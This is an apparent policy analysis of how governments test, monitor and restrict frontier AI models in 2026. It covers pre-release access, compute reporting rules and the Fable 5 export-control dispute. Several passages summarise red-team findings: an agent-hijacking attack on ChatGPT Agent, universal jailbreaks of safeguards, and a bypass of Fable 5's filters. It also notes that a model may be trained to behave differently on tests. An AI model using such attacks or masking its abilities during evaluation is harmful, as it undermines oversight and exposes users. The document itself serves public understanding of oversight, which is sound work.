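The first step is a classified benchmark that tests what a model can do in cyber operations. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop it within 60 days, in consultation with other officials, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the threshold is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity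 and Frontier Model Framework* points out. The order lets developers ask while a model is still under development.

Under the Federal Register text, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, designating a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, because they don't depend on developers for money. Agencies would keep the final decision. The added time and expense would be fairly small for a way to catch errors in tests that the public can't examine.

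Once a model qualifies, the government can have access to it for up to 30 days. This access comes before a narrower release to partners, as the law firm Skadden correctly explains in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Many news reports get the timing wrong. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) puts the 30 days before release to the public, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* says only "before release".

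Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on July 1 and to the public on August 1. Under the order, the government's access could start on June 1. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, access would start on July 2, when partners already had the model. The order therefore gives officials an earlier look, but their 30 days end a month before the public release. It doesn't guarantee them continued access in July or a delay if they find something late.

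The executive order sets a maximum of 30 days for government access to frontier models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft from May had 90 days. A developer could offer two days and stay within the order's terms, or offer none without breaking any rule.

The order's clause against mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, so the government could still restrict releases using its powers under other laws. Ten days after the order was signed, the administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models. Under another clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. The order calls for "appropriate" protection of a developer's secrets, but a developer whose secrets leaked would need some other legal basis for a claim, such as a contract.

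The administration has kept the finished framework secret, so outsiders can't tell how closely the procedure follows the order.

### What the tests have found

The o1 evaluation illustrates what a short test before release can measure. The institutes tested biological knowledge, hacking, and software and AI development. They ran trial versions on practice tasks, fixed problems in their setup, and then ran all the tests twice, fixing more problems in between. For hacking, the American team used 40 challenges from public competitions, in which a model must break into a system and find hidden text. The model got ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped review the transcripts. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had kept private.

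| Hacking test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: challenges solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| US: average success rate of a single attempt | 35% | 30% |
| UK: "technical non-expert" challenges solved at least once in ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| UK: "cybersecurity apprentice" challenges solved at least once in ten attempts | 46% | 46% |

These results suggest that o1 was not a dramatic improvement in hacking, but they are rough. The 10-point lead in the first row is the difference between 18 challenges and 14. By the report's formula, the standard error on each percentage is about 8 points, so the lead could easily be due to the choice of challenges. The testers also spent much less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, and they expected real users to find ways to get better performance from the model.

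CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, had a clearer effect than the o1 test, which was mainly a measurement. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in the product that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, which takes control of an AI agent by feeding it malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access had helped CAISI understand how the product worked, but CAISI attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. The most concrete repair therefore came from testing after release, which a government would lose if it bargained only for access before release.

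The British tests of safeguards also led companies to change their products. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its defenses against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies, and training its filters further. Testers of Anthropic's safeguards found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets around safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests, and the company restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also credits the tests with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details.

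The UK institute needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. The test showed fairly conclusively that the earlier safeguards were weak, but it left open whether the final ones were any better.

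Tests can also warn people other than the developer. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, a level at which no model could solve any before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not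 penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against well-defended companies. The result still led the institute to urge organizations to improve basic security while the model was unavailable to most attackers.

### What testers can't see

All of these evaluations measured how a model behaved when given a task. Without the weights, or at least a way to retrain the model, testers can't easily find out whether it has an ability that the tests didn't reveal, or whether a little extra training would bring one out. They also have to trust that the model they tested is the one the company releases.

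Training records would also show whether a model had seen a test's questions during training, in which case its score may reflect memory more than skill. The UK institute's private challenges reduce this problem, but the American team's 40 challenges were public. The records would also show whether the developer trained the model to behave in a particular way on tests, and how much computing power the developer used.

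Internal use is perhaps the largest gap in government access. A company can use a model in its own research months before releasing it, so a test just before release may come after some of the risk. The UK institute took its July incident as a sign that harm can come from capable agents in internal research, as well as from people who misuse public models. The agreements can cover some internal use, since CAISI has evaluated advanced models that remain unreleased. But CAISI can only ask for a model it knows about, and the announcement of the 2024 agreements didn't define a "major" new model.

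A developer can therefore keep to such an agreement while withholding the weights, training data, its own test results and details of how staff use the model, or while providing the model so late that testers have time only for simple checks. Some of this secrecy is reasonable because of the risk of leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study by the British defense think tank RUSI, nevertheless recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

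Testers' budgets also limit what they can learn. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt at the simulated attack. A model that fails a test on a small budget might pass on a larger one, which a determined attacker might pay for.

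### Would compulsory access work better?

Voluntary access has an obvious weakness, which is that developers can refuse it. In late June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). The framework that officials finished in August leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It therefore excludes leading Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, which an agreement with an American developer would not cover anyway.

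The Congressional Research Service adds that narrow criteria for covered models could leave gaps even among willing developers. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would create a target for attackers, as it would under compulsory access. Participating companies might cooperate more closely with security agencies, it says, but would face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and internal test results.

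Supporters of voluntary access argue that it gets better answers to such questions. A company that wants help may let its engineers discuss weaknesses openly, while one under a legal duty has a reason to hand over only what the law lists and to have its lawyers check every reply. OpenAI and Anthropic report that long collaborations found more than single evaluations could. Anthropic gave testers its list of known vulnerabilities, live scores from its filters and daily contact at critical times, a combination that a legislature would be unlikely to think to require.

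There is good evidence that companies can be candid when they give governments access voluntarily, but it comes from two willing companies describing their own conduct. There is no comparable record of compulsory access.

The cooperation also mostly concerned stopping outsiders from misusing a product, a goal the company and the government largely share. These cases don't show whether a developer would be as open about a finding that might delay a profitable release.

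Access may also be less voluntary than it looks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the review could come to feel mandatory to companies. By August, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called it voluntary "in name only". If so, developers may already be as guarded as they would be under a statute, but without a statute's public rules.

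The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in November 2026, would make access compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA their covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The bill would cover developers that stay out of voluntary agreements and would provide some of the missing records, but it couldn't make engineers volunteer what they know.

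Britain hasn't yet chosen between voluntary testing and a legal requirement. After the July incident its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Britain could have both, since a law that set a minimum level of access wouldn't stop developers from voluntarily offering more. The argument about candor therefore supports continuing the informal cooperation more than it supports going without a legal minimum.

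## Can governments rely on developers to report their own compute?

A developer's training records would show how much computing power went into a model, but government testers rarely see them. A government has to ask the developer or someone else who knows, or estimate the figure from outside. Developers are by far the best source, but a government that relied on their word alone would probably notice only very large understatements. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had mostly overestimated the compute behind its models, so even an honest report can look too low.

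### Counting the operations

For most current language models, training compute is about six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to compute the model's prediction, and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. Only active parameters count, because many models use just some of their parameters for each token.

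Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations. This is about seven times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but below the usual American threshold of 10^26.

That figure covers only the original run. Suppose the developer also did three other things:

- It used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 5 × 10^12 tokens of practice answers and then trained on them. Writing takes two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six, so this adds 8 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^25.
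- It used synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote for training. A larger model, with 10^12 active parameters, wrote a third of the original 3 × 10^13 tokens. This adds 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25.
- It abandoned an earlier attempt at the original run halfway through, which adds 3.6 × 10^25.

| What the developer counts | Operations added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
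| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 |
| Abandoned run | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.44 × 10^26 |

The largest total is twice the smallest. The model crosses the American threshold if the developer counts the abandoned run, or if it counts both the reinforcement learning and the synthetic data. California's definition lists reinforcement learning but not synthetic data or abandoned runs. A recital in the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data, along with pretraining (the original run) and fine-tuning. The case for counting abandoned runs is weaker because they add nothing directly to the finished model, though the developer may have learned a lot from them.

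### The American duty and its repeal

The United States came closest to compulsory compute reporting under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Under the order, the Commerce Department had to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

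The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. When the department proposed a detailed rule in the Federal Register (2024), it explained that the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony. The department argued that the government needed to know which models defense manufacturers could safely build into their products, and which ones adversaries might steal or misuse. This was an indirect way to get safety information, but the requirements were quite extensive. Companies would have had to describe how they protected their weights, and report any tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find software flaws or copy itself.

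On January 26, 2024, the department first sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. A survey like this works only if officials already know which companies to ask. The rule the department proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to come forward themselves. It set the thresholds at 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster with fast internal connections, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and answered the department's follow-up questions. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them.

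President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and the department never finished the rule. The repeal did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could revive the reporting duty without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act's powers. The president after that could repeal it just as easily.

### What developers must report in December 2026

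The EU's AI Act now imposes the clearest compulsory reporting duty. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice should usually arrive before training ends. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its developer has not reported it.

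The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the model's training compute, training time and energy use, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach them.

The lower threshold makes disputes over counting less important for frontier developers. In the worked example, the developer has to notify the Commission whatever compute it counts, because the original run alone is well over 10^25. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, which makes no difference to this developer but would matter for a smaller one with a model at 0.9 × 10^25.

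No US federal law requires developers to report their compute. According to Tam's *United States*, a November survey of American rules, the voluntary review under the June 2026 order selects models by their cyber ability rather than their compute, and the bills in Congress that would impose requirements have not become law. State laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, a developer therefore uses its own compute count to decide whether the law covers it.

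| | US duty, 2023 to January 2025 | EU duty | US federal position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Order 14110, under the Defense Production Act | AI Act | Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 a second (proposed) | 10^25 operations | Secret test of cyber ability |
| What the company reports | Training plans, security, test results; location and power of clusters | That a model meets the threshold; its training compute on request | No compute figure |
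| Recipient | Commerce Department | European Commission | None |
| Timing | Every quarter (proposed) | Within two weeks | None |

The American reporting duty covered hardware as well as models, while the European one covers only models. Hardware reports would help a government check model reports, because a company can't have trained a model on chips it couldn't access.

### Who else could confirm a figure?

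Nearly all the evidence for a compute report is in the developer's files. Someone with the finished weights could count the parameters but not the training tokens, so they couldn't use the formula to calculate compute.

An inspector can also calculate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run, and the share of that speed the chips achieved in practice. For instance, 20,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of it for 104 days, perform about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. But if the inspector knows only that the share was between 30% and 50%, the total could be anywhere from 5.4 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25. That estimate is precise enough to catch a developer that reports a tenth of the compute it used, but not one that leaves out its reinforcement learning.

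Cloud providers could supply some of these numbers, because they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs. But a provider may not know whether a customer used the chips to train a model or to serve users. Some developers also have no outside provider. Google, for example, designs its own chips, runs its own data centers and trains its own models, so a government could not check its figures against those of a separate cloud provider or chip designer.

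Sales records from independent chip makers help establish how much computing power a company could have, but they don't show what the company did with the chips or whether it resold them.

Power records are useful mainly for runs that are both large and fast. The figures below assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

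| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in 29 days | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations in six months | 16,000 | 22 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations in six months | 1,600 | 2.2 megawatts |

A grid operator would notice the first of these, but the last could fit in an ordinary data center. The 16,000 chips would also fall far below the cluster threshold in the 2024 rule, which is about 100,000 chips if each has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. So a developer willing to take longer could have trained a reportable model on a cluster it didn't have to report, and the government would have had no hardware report to compare with the developer's account of the model.

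Financial accounts are even less precise. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If an hour on one of the chips above costs $2, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic could afford many such runs, but would struggle to spot an undeclared one.

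Inspections could do much better. A developer could save copies of the weights at intervals during training, and an inspector could rerun a short stretch to check that training from one copy produces the next. This would expose an invented training log, but not a run the developer never reported. To rule out unreported runs, the inspector would have to account for what all the developer's chips were doing, which would mean seeing a great deal of confidential work.

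Checks between countries are even harder. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty in which NATO members and China cap the compute used to train any one model. Finke points out that even when a condition is unambiguous, evidence that all signatories trust may be hard to produce. Finke also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply. The fastest frontier data center build so far took around four months, so a list of facilities that inspectors checked once a year could be badly out of date. In the invented treaty between Astria and Belmar, Belmar would have to trust both the developer's count and Astria's willingness to question it.

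### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's chief science officer wrote on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This is unusually direct evidence of how well outsiders estimate compute. The figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models took "considerably less", according to a discussion of the disclosure on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

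Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading frontier models with roughly 10^27 operations, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both statements could be true, because Kaplan's covers most Claude models but not necessarily the largest, and does not cover other companies' models. Even so, a legislator who took 10^27 as typical of the frontier would think that frontier models were well above a threshold of 10^26, when most of a leading developer's models fall below it.

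If the 2024 rule had been in force, Anthropic could have truthfully treated most of its 2026 models as below the threshold. The European threshold works better because it covers any model between 10^25 and 10^26. The obvious response would be to lower the American threshold to 10^25, but Sacks objected that this could burden small developers and help their richer rivals. Applying the rule only to developers above a minimum revenue, as California already does for its heavier duties, would answer much of that objection.

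A lower threshold would also need further reductions, because training keeps getting more efficient. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who makes outside estimates of training compute, gives an example based on Claude Fable 5.0. If that model took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods make training about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10^26. Both inputs are guesses, but they illustrate how the compute needed for a given level of capability could fall from well above a threshold to right on it within a year.

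Compute is a loose guide to capability, and so are some of the proposed replacements. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. These comparisons are a reason to count reinforcement learning in any compute report, because a figure for pretraining alone would have the same defect.

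#### Could outsiders catch a false report?

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov now thinks some of them are among the models Kaplan meant, in which case the guess was at least three times too high for those. To lower the estimate, Nesov changed several assumptions at once, including the arithmetic precision, the chips' efficiency, and the number of tokens per parameter. Outsiders can evidently reach very different estimates from the same public facts.

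Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and reports 9 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. An outsider who had estimated 3 × 10^26 would be right to suspect the report, but would have been just as suspicious of an honest developer who reported the same number. After Kaplan's post, the outsider might also be more willing to believe a low figure, which would help a dishonest developer.

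On the forum, backslashN argued that the disclosure was "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since they rely on dangerous projects needing clusters large enough to watch. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Monitoring large clusters would catch most attempts if those capabilities still take several times 10^26 operations, but not if a few thousand chips are enough.

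The episode does support relying on developers to some extent. No law required Anthropic to publish the figure, and it was more accurate than the public estimates governments could have used. Still, Kaplan gave an upper limit for "most" models rather than a total for each one. A regulator deciding whether a particular model was above the threshold would need that model's total.

### Compute that no training run explains

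California's governor has recommended letting the state cap how much computing power a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The proposal, which isn't law, would be difficult to apply using only reports on finished models, because much of the relevant work is experiments that never produce one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes an economic case for such a limit. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress in AI software is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work by AI, so doubling research compute with labor fixed makes progress about 37% faster. After accounting for the growth in compute, Tadepalli calculates that AI contributed less than half of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, compared with an earlier estimate of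 80%.

Anthropic has begun to publish some figures on its own compute use. In one week of July 2026, it used 6% of its research compute for safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A share like this is harder to verify than a total because an inspector must also agree with the company on which experiments count as safety work.

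The timing of a training run is just as hard to verify from outside. Anthropic said in November that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run from that month to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new run begin. Tech Trenches still believed that the company had moved something, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

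Outside evaluators working inside the company could check all of these claims. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor figures such as its compute allocation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided an early example in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

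Secrecy is less of an obstacle to checking compute thresholds. An evaluator could see the full training logs and publish only whether the total was above or below 10^26 operations, so competitors would learn very little. The government would still depend on the developer to give the evaluator access and disclose every training run, unless a law gave officials something like the inspection powers in the Defense Production Act.

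## Who decides when a model is released?

A government may learn from tests or compute reports that a model is dangerous and still have no power to keep it from the public. In the United States, developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline within hours, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model to a short list of companies at the White House's request.

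A release decision can involve the government in four ways:

| Arrangement | Who can stop the release | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides alone | The developer | Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview from the public in April |
| The developer consults officials | The developer, once it has heard their views | The White House opposes wider access to Mythos Preview in the spring |
| The two agree on conditions | The developer, which has promised to wait or to limit access | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies in June |
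| The state can forbid release | The government | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June |

These arrangements are hard to separate in practice. A developer that fears a prohibition may accept conditions it would otherwise refuse, so a government can obtain a release agreement without using a power to prohibit release, and perhaps without having one.

### Choosing who gets a model first

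Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give organizations that secure important software access to Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. The roughly 50 initial partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to CyberScoop. By early June the model had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations in 15 countries.

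Those flaws are a good argument for staged release, because defenders could start fixing them before the public had the model. But whoever picks the partners also gives them a commercial advantage over security firms outside the program. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new center of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

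Claims Journal reported in May that the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos. Anthropic announced a large expansion about a month later, and it is unclear whether the White House had dropped its objection or Anthropic had changed the plan.

Under the June executive order, the government shares in choosing "trusted partners", but an excluded company doesn't learn why it was left out or whom to ask. In August, De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) noted that the criteria for selecting approved organizations were still unpublished.

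### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 episode

On June 9, 2026, a week after the order, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

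A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic now needed a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Americans could legally keep using both, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

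On June 26, Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter. Organizations on an attached list could use Mythos 5 again without a license, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), about 100 organizations regained access, which was roughly half the number in Glasswing before the order. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

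#### The government's reasons

Officials said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic would not deal with it. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted by IAPP).

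Officials also thought Anthropic should have known better. Multiple sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told the company that this release would be the first test of the June order. Administration officials claimed the bypass gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. They may have had another motive, since Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* tied the export controls to fears that a Chinese organization had obtained Mythos.

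Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Kessler said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether the bureau had done that analysis itself, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments.

#### Anthropic's account

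Anthropic says that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's deployment. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

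Anthropic also disputed how much the bypass mattered. After two weeks of checks, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot, could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's tests. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw this small, no developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts.

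#### Which account is better supported?

The two sides disagree about whether the bypass gave users anything they couldn't get elsewhere, which outsiders could check. Anthropic has the better evidence on this point, because it named the models it had compared and the government published no evaluation. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view. If that account is right, it is awkward for Kessler, who had pointed to CAISI as the government's assessor.

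Whether Anthropic took the warning seriously is much harder to judge. The evidence is mostly anonymous officials and anonymous company sources contradicting each other.

In a June 18 letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked which evaluations the department had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls. They requested answers by June 26. When the controls ended on June 30, it was still unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

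### What did each side get?

Anthropic's most concrete concession was a new filter that it trained while working with the government. The filter blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had built the filter and CAISI had tested it by the time the company announced that the controls had ended.

On June 30 Anthropic also published four commitments. It said that they reflect both existing work and new proposals:

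| Commitment | What existed before | What seems new |
|---|---|---|
| Give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | CAISI's testing agreement, and government tests of safeguards since at least 2025 | "Expanded" access, with Anthropic staff assigned to work beside the testers |
| Quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse, tell the government, and share the new safeguards for testing | The 2023 pledge to "work toward" sharing such information | Threat reports before publication; a part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order created |
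| Provide dedicated teams, computing power and expertise for joint research | Joint research under the testing agreement | The dedicated teams and the allocation of compute |
| Work toward a shared, voluntary security and testing standard for the industry | The 2023 pledge to join a forum on safety standards | Tests and tools that the government can apply to other developers |

None of the four commitments is enforceable as published. Anthropic gives no deadlines, amounts or penalties, and it leaves itself considerable room to decide which models "materially advance" the frontier and which jailbreaks are "significant". An outsider could check whether the new teams exist, but not whether an allocation of compute is large enough to count as "significant".

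The commitments also don't cover the subject of the dispute. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a release if government testers object, or to withdraw a model when officials ask. The two sides may have a further understanding that they haven't published. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter of June 26 recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but didn't elaborate. Lutnick later wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the June order set up only a voluntary review.

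In return, the government lifted the restrictions it had imposed 18 days earlier. It made no public promise to use clearer criteria, give more notice or present its evidence before acting again. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to reconsider the license requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organizations "at any time". The June 30 withdrawal ended those controls, but he could presumably impose new ones by sending another letter.

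A developer that disappoints officials risks losing its product for weeks, and that risk probably does more to hold Anthropic to its word than anything in the text. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path.

### A severity scale written by companies

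Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how bad the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. This is private rule-making, because the companies hope governments will use the scale too, and a government might use it to decide when to step in.

The draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return rates a jailbreak on four points:

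- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but may not lower it. This is a sensible precaution, because the scale was written by the companies whose products it will apply to. However, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0, whatever its other scores.

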